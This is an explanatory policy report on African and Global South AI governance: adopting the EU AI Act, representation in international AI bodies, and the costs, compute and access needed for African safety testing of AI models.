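The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to high-risk ones. Kenya's bill borrows heavily from it, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). Some Kenyan technology policy specialists thought the bill premature and too influenced by foreign models (Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*).

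The arguments for copying European rules are mostly practical. A South African company that sells software to a German hospital, or to a supplier of that hospital, will find European requirements in its contracts whatever the South African government decides. If South African law requires the same documents, the company prepares them once. A small ministry also saves years of drafting, and its lawyers can learn from European court decisions. Morocco has already aligned its data protection rules closely with Europe's because it wants to serve European markets.

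The first objection to such rules is cost. The Lawyers Hub report puts the initial cost of complying with the EU act at €193,000 to €330,000 for the provider of a high-risk system, and above €400,000 with annual maintenance. The range matches a 2021 study led by the think tank CEPS for the European Commission, which estimated the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already had such a system, such as a maker of medical devices, would pay much less. The estimate also predates the final act and reflects European salaries, so it is a poor guide to what a Kenyan law would cost a Kenyan company.

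Even so, importing the duties without the penalties may give companies little financial reason to comply. The maximum fine in Kenya's bill is roughly a fifth of the lowest of these estimates. If compliance in Kenya cost anything like as much as in Europe, a company that considered only money would do better to break the law and pay the fine.

A copied law may also be cruder than the original. The EU act lists particular high-risk uses within a sector, such as software that decides who gets into a school, and it exempts some minor tasks. Kenya's bill, as Parliament summarises it, covers systems used in whole sectors, including agriculture, which isn't on the European list. Read literally, it could require a human rights assessment for a program that arranges a school timetable or a chatbot that advises farmers on when to plant beans. The committee would have much less reason to worry about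 start-ups if the bill had followed this part of the EU act more closely.

The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so an African government that copied them now could be enforcing them before anyone knows how well they work. It could start with a few uses that already affect many of its citizens, such as automated decisions on loans and welfare, and add others once its regulator has shown it can handle the first complaints.

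The regulator would still need money. The Lawyers Hub report proposes a $200 million fund to build up African AI governance over five years. Divided equally among the 54 countries, that is about $740,000 a year each, which might pay for a small team of inspectors but not much testing.

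## How much influence do African and other Global South states have on international AI rules?

A government that copies the EU AI Act adopts rules it had no part in writing. International talks could give African governments an earlier say. They now have seats in most of the main venues, including a fifth of the seats on the UN's scientific panel, but these venues don't make binding law. No African state was among the first signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026, in which AI companies made commitments about their most advanced models.

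### What each venue can decide

The best-known venue is a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments usually sign a joint statement, and companies make voluntary commitments. A country that ignores a statement it signed faces no penalty, but the summits affect what officials work on next. For example, the international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members develop and compare tests for advanced models, but the network can't stop a company from releasing a model.

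The UN General Assembly set up two further bodies in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Its role is scientific, not regulatory (UN News, 2026), and its reports feed into the Dialogue, where member states discuss international approaches. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the panel released its preliminary report. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations.

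All UN members can take part in the Dialogue, so African states have the most weight there by number, with 54 of the 193 members. But because the Dialogue is a discussion, their numbers don't translate into decisions.

The ITU launched a fifth venue, the AI for Good Global Commission, on 2 July 2026. Its 40 members, who come from governments, companies and international organisations, are supposed to find practical ways to build trust in AI and spread its benefits. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is a co-chair. Munga also lists the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the telecoms company MTN, so at least six members are African. No other region has as many policymakers on the commission. However, the commission can only make recommendations. Its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, made more than 70 in 15 years, and its target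 of getting everyone online has not been met.

### Counting the seats

| Body or text | African members or signatories | Others from the Global South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 3 (Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda) | 6 | 28 countries |
| Institutes' network, 2024 | 1 (Kenya) | 0 | 10 founding members |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 7 (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa) | 9 | 58 countries |
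| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 8 (from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda) | 10 | 40 experts |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 6 countries |

The third column includes China but leaves out Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. The figures for the 2025 statement come from the list the Prime Minister of Canada published. The African Union Commission also signed that statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

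Africa has 28% of the UN's member states and 18 to 20% of the world's people, so its representation is roughly proportional to its population only on the scientific panel. Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI policy for the UN, said Africa's representation there exceeded expectations. But the panel's members don't represent governments, so the Nigerian member can't commit Nigeria to anything or block a text on its behalf.

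The same few governments also tend to participate. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both summit texts in the table. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major AI governance discussions.

Some invitations come from groups of rich countries. The G7 listed Egypt and Kenya among five partner countries for its June 2026 summit at Évian, which included a working lunch with business leaders on the safe and fast deployment of AI (G7 Information Centre (2026)). The Paris meeting in November continued the contacts made at Évian, but neither Egypt's leader nor Kenya's attended.

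### What Kenya gains from the institutes' network

When the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member. The others were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, India and Brazil were not founding members. The network has since removed "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

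Membership lets Kenya help design tests. Kenya took part in the joint language test published in January 2026, in which Kiswahili was the only African language. The test probably would not have covered any African language without Kenya's involvement.

Kenya may also gain some influence over agreements it hasn't signed. Signatories of the Paris Call plan to base their evaluations partly on the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If Kenyan officials persuaded the network to change how it tests refusals in other languages, the change could reach developers through those evaluations.

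The network doesn't appear to have solved the problem of access to models. The joint test used open-weight models, which anyone can download. Institutes usually get access to closed models before release through separate agreements with the companies, the best known of which are with the British and American institutes. In February 2026, more than a year after Kenya joined the network, its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, still listed access to models for evaluation among African scientists' needs.

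### Do Global South governments want the same things?

Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a round table held in New Delhi during the India summit, at which Thigo objected to AI systems that make Africans dependent and to those that take African data while the value accumulates elsewhere. He accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but he considered threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency more urgent. He wanted African governments to use companies' interest in their markets to demand safety benchmarks and audits, and he told governments to stop competing over who could build the best data centres.

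The other four governments also stress access and development, with different emphases:

- **South Africa** held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development.
- **India** co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said there that governance must also ensure access, especially for the Global South, which most lacks computing power, talent, data and money.
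- **Brazil** hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group that also includes China, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. Their joint statement put the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate under its own laws.
- **China** published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same month, which also supports a central role for the UN. Its premier proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

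All five countries signed the 2025 Paris statement, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. States can easily agree on words this general, but their interests diverge once a rule would make somebody lose money or power.

Countries that sell AI and countries that buy it can have different interests in how it is regulated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. A rule that made developers pay for harm abroad would help Kenyan users but cost Chinese companies money.

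In a July 2026 statement published by CIPESA (2026), two civil society coalitions call for applying "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Under this principle, which comes from climate negotiations, all countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or can do more about it, should carry more of the burden. The UN climate convention treats China as a developing country. The coalitions, however, blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI, so they would presumably want China to carry more of the burden, and the Chinese government might like the principle much less if it were applied that way.

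A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can keep its data in the country, and the developer can't later withdraw access. But other people can remove the model's safeguards, and the UN panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse. So Kenya has reasons both to want powerful open-weight models and to fear them. China has a commercial interest in keeping them legal, since its companies make many of the best ones.

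**Surveillance.** The same coalitions want governments everywhere to suspend the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as remote biometric recognition. CIPESA, a member of one coalition, is based in Kampala, where police credit facial recognition cameras with hundreds of arrests. Uganda's government would probably resist the demand. Counting African seats doesn't show whether governments or their critics are heard in disagreements like this.

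**Data across borders.** In its submission to the Geneva Dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked for compatible national rules, partly so that African businesses can expand into other countries. The coalitions put more weight on each country's control over its data, which they call "development sovereignty".

### What the UN panel found about risk in the Global South

The panel gives several reasons why the same AI system may be more dangerous in a poorer country. Public bodies there often rely on foreign software and have fewer people who can respond when something goes wrong. Systems also work less well where developers had little local data. When a country rents computing power from abroad, the supplier or its government can also threaten to cut it off.

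The panel warns that safeguards, besides being weaker in low-resource languages, may not fit how people use technology locally. Its example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that involves mobile money and local languages. A filter tuned to catch fake emails from American banks might miss such a scam.

The panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". In a sentence telling a patient that they had received intravenous antibiotics, it replaced the antibiotics with insecticides. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for such high-stakes uses unless someone has adapted and tested it for the language and setting.

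The panel also cites an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes from images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries.

The panel admits that its evidence comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. One of its claims about Africa also seems too favourable. It writes that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from AI support for clinicians, but the trials at Penda Health did not clearly show that patients got healthier.

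The panel's mandate also limits what it can do about inequality. In April the South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, set out priorities for the panel that included sharing the benefits of AI. The panel's report describes how concentrated those benefits are and says that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General "may help". But the panel can't tell any government to pay into the fund, because its findings may inform policy but not prescribe it.

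### Who signed the Paris Call?

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. They included the leaders of eight other countries, of which Sierra Leone was the only one in Africa. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories of the resulting declaration, but not Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, which also attended. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

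Sierra Leone's absence from the list doesn't mean its government opposes such agreements. President Julius Maada Bio supports more cooperation on the security of frontier models and wants Africa to have a greater voice in governing them, according to his office's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*.

The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed either, and that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. But the United States can still pressure the companies within its borders, whereas Sierra Leone depends far more on what others agree.

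António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a broader agreement. When the panel launched its report in July, he warned that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have, and he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

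If the General Assembly negotiates that framework, African states will have 28% of the votes. That would be a much stronger position than waiting for an invitation from Paris, particularly if they first agreed on their demands through the African Union, as Segun and colleagues recommend. But most Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and none can make an American company open its models to inspection.

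### One proposal, from New Delhi to Paris

Showing influence requires evidence that someone's proposal changed a text, which is harder to establish than attendance. One proposal that can be traced through 2026 is to test AI systems under the conditions in which people in the Global South use them.

In February, the India summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. The Observatory describes them as an effort to gather more evidence on how people in the Global South use frontier AI, and on safety and testing there.

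Before July, the Observatory, which the Global Center on AI Governance runs, asked the Geneva Dialogue to strengthen the implementation of those commitments. It wanted evidence of how AI performs against "context-specific benchmarks". It had consulted experts across the continent, including a Ugandan data protection official and a Meta employee, so the proposal came from African experts, not an African government.

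In July, the UN panel wrote in a report that evaluators must examine the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and "not the model alone". This is very close to Orembo's argument about deployment risk.

**November.** The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color reports that the evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Its detailed account of the commitments doesn't mention languages or tests in local conditions.

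The idea therefore reached the scientific assessment but apparently not the priorities that developers accepted in Paris. It was not necessarily rejected, because different people wrote the Paris Call for a narrower purpose and may never have considered the Observatory's submission.

The Observatory also can't be credited with the panel's wording, because researchers elsewhere had already made the same point and the submission was addressed to the Dialogue rather than the panel. The panel's eight African members may have argued for it, but the panel's report doesn't record who proposed what. The Observatory has asked the Dialogue to track and publish whose input shaped its final decisions, which would make such influence much easier to check.

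The Paris Call might still help African users in other ways. Signatories agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, where a health ministry in Accra could read them before buying a system. Policymakers also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The Observatory had asked for a global system of redress for a similar reason, but the Paris promise is narrower. It might cover a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in several countries, but probably not foreign software that wrongly refused a loan to a trader in Kampala.

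### Png's three roles, four years later

In her 2022 paper, Png proposed three roles for Global South governments, researchers and activists in AI governance. They could challenge processes that exclude them, contribute expertise about harm, and develop other ways of governing AI.

African and other Global South states have made the most progress in contributing expertise. Png argued that people close to a harm understand it in ways that distant officials don't. Since then, the UN panel has gained its African members and the institutes' network has tested models in Kiswahili. But experts can take part and still fail to persuade others of their priorities, as the Paris Call suggests. Png also wanted global bodies to pay for the contributions they request from civil society. In 2026 the Observatory was still asking for travel money and for meetings in African cities.

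The record on challenging unfair processes is weaker. Civil society bluntly said in the July statement that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy", but governments have mostly signed the texts that others offered them. At the 2025 Paris summit, the refusals of the United States and Britain drew the most attention, because a statement on AI loses more without the United States than without a small state such as Djibouti. Small states can make a refusal matter mainly by joining with others, as India, Indonesia and South Africa did over data flows in 2019.

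Png sorted the alternatives by whether people work inside existing institutions, outside them or beyond them. Working outside them includes forming coalitions such as the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries in the UN. The network of African, Indian and Brazilian organisations that launched in February 2026 is a newer, non-governmental coalition. Working beyond them means communities build technology on their own terms, as Masakhane does for African languages. Masakhane isn't fully independent of the industry, though. Google funds its African Languages Hub, as Tombe and Kilungu note.

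Money is a problem for most of these alternatives. The UN's Global Digital Compact called for countries to share technical knowledge and computing resources, but Tombe and Kilungu wrote in May 2026 that the UN had taken no steps to create mechanisms for this. The $60 billion fund that African governments announced in Kigali has yet to get under way, according to Munga.

Png's "paradox of participation" fits much of this record, because Global South states have gained seats faster than money or power over decisions, but that doesn't justify dismissing every gain. Kenya's membership in the institutes' network has already brought a Kiswahili test to testers from eight other governments, and Kenya could achieve more by using its membership to ask for access to closed models.

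A stricter test of influence is whether a Global South demand has changed what a technology company must do. The clearest African examples so far are Nigeria's $220 million fine against Meta and the Kenyan rulings that let moderators sue the company. Nigerian and Kenyan institutions took these actions under national law, independently of international summits.

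## Could Africa test AI systems for itself?

A regulator that wants to fine a company or cancel a contract over a faulty AI system needs evidence of the fault. African teams can already collect much of that evidence for products on the market, because tests such as checking a chatbot's answers in Hausa are fairly cheap. They can't yet examine the strongest closed models before release. By December 2026, none of the main proposals for a shared African testing body had led to one.

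### What a test involves

A health ministry that wanted to know whether a chatbot gives pregnant women safe advice in Hausa would need:

- access to the model, through an ordinary account, an agreement with the developer, or a copy the ministry can run itself;
- compute to run the model, or money to pay someone else to run it;
- staff who can design the test so that a lucky answer or an odd wording doesn't decide the result;
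- Hausa speakers, some of them midwives, to judge the answers;
- a regulator or buyer who can act on a bad result.

Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, but had no AI regulatory framework and had not finished its data protection bill, according to iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*. If the institute's researchers found a dangerous chatbot, they could publish the finding, but Namibia would have no AI regulator to order a correction.

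The amount of compute needed depends on the test. Asking a model 20,000 questions takes little, since a single server would finish in less than two and a half days even at ten seconds per answer, one after another. Testing what an AI agent can do takes far more compute, because testers let it attempt long tasks many times, often with a second model to grade the attempts. Segun and colleagues say that a shortage of compute makes such automated evaluations, a core part of many safety institutes' work, difficult for African groups.

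### The price of 60,000 judgements

A test with 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages produces 20,000 answers from one model. If three people label each answer as safe or unsafe, so that a majority can settle disagreements, they make 60,000 judgements. At two minutes each, the labelling would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Thirty people, three for each language, could finish it in about 67 hours each.

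TechCabal reported that Sama employees said they earned $2 an hour and that business partners had proposed $12. The judging would cost $4,000 at the lower rate and $24,000 at the higher one. An institute that paid people $2 an hour to read about abuse and suicide would invite the same complaints that moderators have made about Sama. Midwives and lawyers would probably cost more than $12 an hour.

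Testing five models in 25 languages would take 750,000 judgements and 25,000 hours, which would cost $300,000 at the higher rate. Writing the prompts and managing the work would cost extra, and the institute would have to repeat the test as developers released new models. Even so, $300,000 is less than half of what the governance fund proposed in the Lawyers Hub report would give each African country per year.

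Finding the judges may be harder than paying them. Three nurses who read Swahili well are easy to find, but UbuntuGuard had no Ewe speaker to check its translations.

### Where are the processors?

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where the largest cloud companies keep graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI computing. It sorts countries into a "Compute North", which hosts GPUs suited to training AI models, a "Compute South", which hosts GPUs better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert", which has no GPUs in the public cloud. The paper argues that a state that hosts AI compute is probably better able to impose its rules on AI systems.

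The same researchers later looked at nine leading cloud providers and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. South Africa was the only African country among them, according to Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*. A survey of nine large providers can miss university clusters and smaller African companies, so other African countries may still have some AI processors.

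African companies are adding computing capacity. Cassava Technologies has more than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town and hopes to have 40,000 across the continent by 2030, which would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity (Bannier, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). A second site, in Johannesburg, has no confirmed construction date. In August 2026 three companies announced another South African AI cloud with more than 400 Nvidia GPUs (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 are backing a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that is still under development. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts Africa's total at roughly 15,000 GPUs, fewer than a single planned campus in the United Arab Emirates would hold.

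Cassava's existing sites filled up sooner than the company expected, so a tester who needs processors in the month before an election may not be able to get them.

The University of Cape Town (UCT) is building the African Compute Initiative, a shared computing cluster for university researchers. Canada's IDRC lists total funding of 8.4 million Canadian dollars over three years (*Africa Compute Initiative*). In March 2026, UCT aimed to have the cluster running within 12 months. It also aimed for about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third (*UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). Researchers with unreliable internet connections will be able to submit a job and collect the results later. The Mozilla Foundation will also provide cloud access, according to AI4D's *African Compute Initiative*.

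The university's safety hub expects to use the cluster for AI safety research, but will have to share it with people working on languages, health and weather forecasting. At a planning workshop in May, the UCT statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy pointed out that ideas of fairness such as equal shares, equal waiting times and equal access for institutions can conflict (Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*). If everyone waits equally long, a team that has to check an election chatbot before polling day can't go ahead of others.

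Testers can also rent processors abroad, so the shortage of local processors limits training and large research projects more than it limits a basic test of safeguards in Hausa. Local machines matter more when a test uses patient records that can't leave the country, or when foreign cloud services cost too much.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What a tester can check | What the tester can't check |
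|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | The answers that the public gets | The model before release or without its filters |
| Agreement with the developer | Possibly unreleased versions, or ones with weaker safeguards | Anything the developer chooses to withhold |
| Open-weight model | The same version repeatedly, its internal workings, and the effects of retraining | How closed products behave |

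An ordinary account is useful for testing because it lets testers see what a nurse in Kano would see, including any filters the company has added, and because the company's servers do the computing. But the company can change the model overnight, and it may block an account that sends hundreds of requests for help with fraud.

Safety institutes get deeper access through voluntary agreements, as Orembo notes, so a company can refuse a new African institute without breaking any rule. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the New Delhi round table that AI companies understand "market pressure, not necessarily regulatory pressure" (Digital Watch). A government could apply that pressure by refusing to buy a product unless testers get access. A company might ignore one small ministry, so Segun and colleagues want African states to negotiate with technology companies together, through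 an annual African Union forum.

Researchers don't need permission to test open-weight models. A hospital can test one on confidential records without sending them abroad, and the developer can't change the hospital's copy during the test. Researchers can also look inside the model, as Oppong and colleagues did when they searched for the missing refusals. Thigo wants Africans to build their own models, possibly from open-source ones, so that they have an alternative to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

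Tests of open-weight models are a poor guide to closed ones, though. In the AfriGuard test, Llama 3.1 8B was much less safe in African languages than in English, while the closed GPT-5.6 Luna did almost equally well in both. A ministry that used Llama to predict how OpenAI's model behaves would have wrongly expected a large safety gap between languages. Having the weights doesn't make a model easy to understand either. Jonathan Shock, who leads the Cape Town cluster, said at the round table that "it's really difficult to tell what's actually happening in there".

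### Three proposals for a shared body

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute that would test models developed in Africa, study risks and advise governments. It would also seek enough compute to evaluate frontier models. Putting African models first seems odd, because most of the AI that Africans use comes from abroad.

They also propose an early warning system that would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, and would be tested for accuracy in more than 25 African languages. Journalists and peacebuilders could use the warnings to respond to dangerous rumours before they spread. But a system that scans messages in 25 languages would also be very useful to an intelligence service like Mali's, so the institute would need firm limits on what it collected and who could see it.

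Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, suggest starting smaller, with a temporary working group of African experts that Smart Africa's planned Africa AI Council would convene immediately. The group would develop a common position on AI risks and represent the council abroad. A permanent task force would then check whether AI models in use met its safety standards.

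They prefer to start regionally because other experts' plans for national AI governance take 12 to 24 months or longer, and many countries lack the people to act sooner. National units would grow in the meantime, and the task force would gradually become a place for them to exchange methods. The three authors overstate one part of their case when they write of Africa's "exclusion" from discussions in the international network of safety institutes, which Kenya had joined six months earlier.

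Orembo wants a regional institute operating through the African Union because she doubts that 54 countries could each build a sophisticated testing institution. She also wants civil society groups involved because they often encounter harms long before officials record them.

By December 2026, the Brookings proposal had come closest to being acted on, because its intended host, the Africa AI Council, existed. Smart Africa's board formally established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council first met in person at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships but does not mention a safety working group.

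There is no sign yet of an African Union institute or of the early warning system. The Cape Town hub does some of the research that Segun and colleagues had in mind, but it is a university project with no authority over companies or governments.

### A national centre in Eswatini

The newest attempt to build a testing body is in Eswatini, one of Africa's smallest countries. On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, which provides AI expertise, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. They plan to train auditors and regulators and to hold a summit in July 2027. The laboratory that would test AI systems is still a proposal (The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

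The centre may later certify AI systems, but first it needs validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. It also plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company could have excellent written procedures and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in siSwati, so the centre would have to test the chatbot's answers too. The centre also plans to help businesses adopt AI, so it would need to keep its advisers separate from its certifiers.

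### Staff and rivalry between states

Thigo told the round table that the continent lacks the talent for this work, inside and outside government. UCT plans to hire only four new technical staff for its cluster. The NZ Herald reports that countries with little AI compute also struggle to keep skilled people, but there are no figures on how many African testers leave or how much more they earn elsewhere. Two leaders of the Global Center on AI Governance have taken posts at foreign universities, though pay may not have been the reason. An institute could reduce the problem by sharing staff with universities, so that people could test systems without giving up a research career.

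Governments may also disagree about who should be in charge. Rwanda's president chairs Smart Africa's board, which includes company representatives and 42 heads of state. Wiaterek and colleagues want their working group to be independent enough to collaborate widely, but its experts might still hesitate to report that a member state's police use faulty facial recognition. An African Union institute would face the same problem. Governments might also compete to host it, as Thigo complained they were already doing over data centres.

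### Continental, national or foreign tests?

Foreign institutes are best placed to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, because they have the specialists and the access, and the answer varies little between countries. But a model that refuses such a request in English may not refuse it in isiZulu. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when asked in isiZulu. African testers could check refusals in languages such as isiZulu without repeating the whole weapons study.

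A continental body makes most sense for language testing, because many African languages cross borders. If Nigeria, Niger and Ghana each tested the same chatbot in Hausa with 2,000 prompts and three judges, they would pay for 18,000 judgements when 6,000 might do. Finland used the same reasoning when it shared the cost of its supercomputer Lumi with other countries. Each country gets part of a machine it couldn't have bought alone, as an official of the company that runs Lumi explains in iAfrica's *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*.

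National bodies have to do the rest. Finding out why a welfare system cut off a family requires reading the ministry's records, which a continental institute has no power to demand. Kenya has started with a regulatory sandbox, in which its Communications Authority supervises new AI applications. Orembo says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

The most practical arrangement seems to be a small continental team that writes the tests, keeps a list of paid judges in each language and negotiates with companies, while national regulators examine the systems their own ministries use. The team could begin with ordinary accounts, without waiting for special access, and publish how each chatbot on sale in Africa answers the same medical questions in ten languages. The results would need to name the products, which the joint test of January 2026 did not do.
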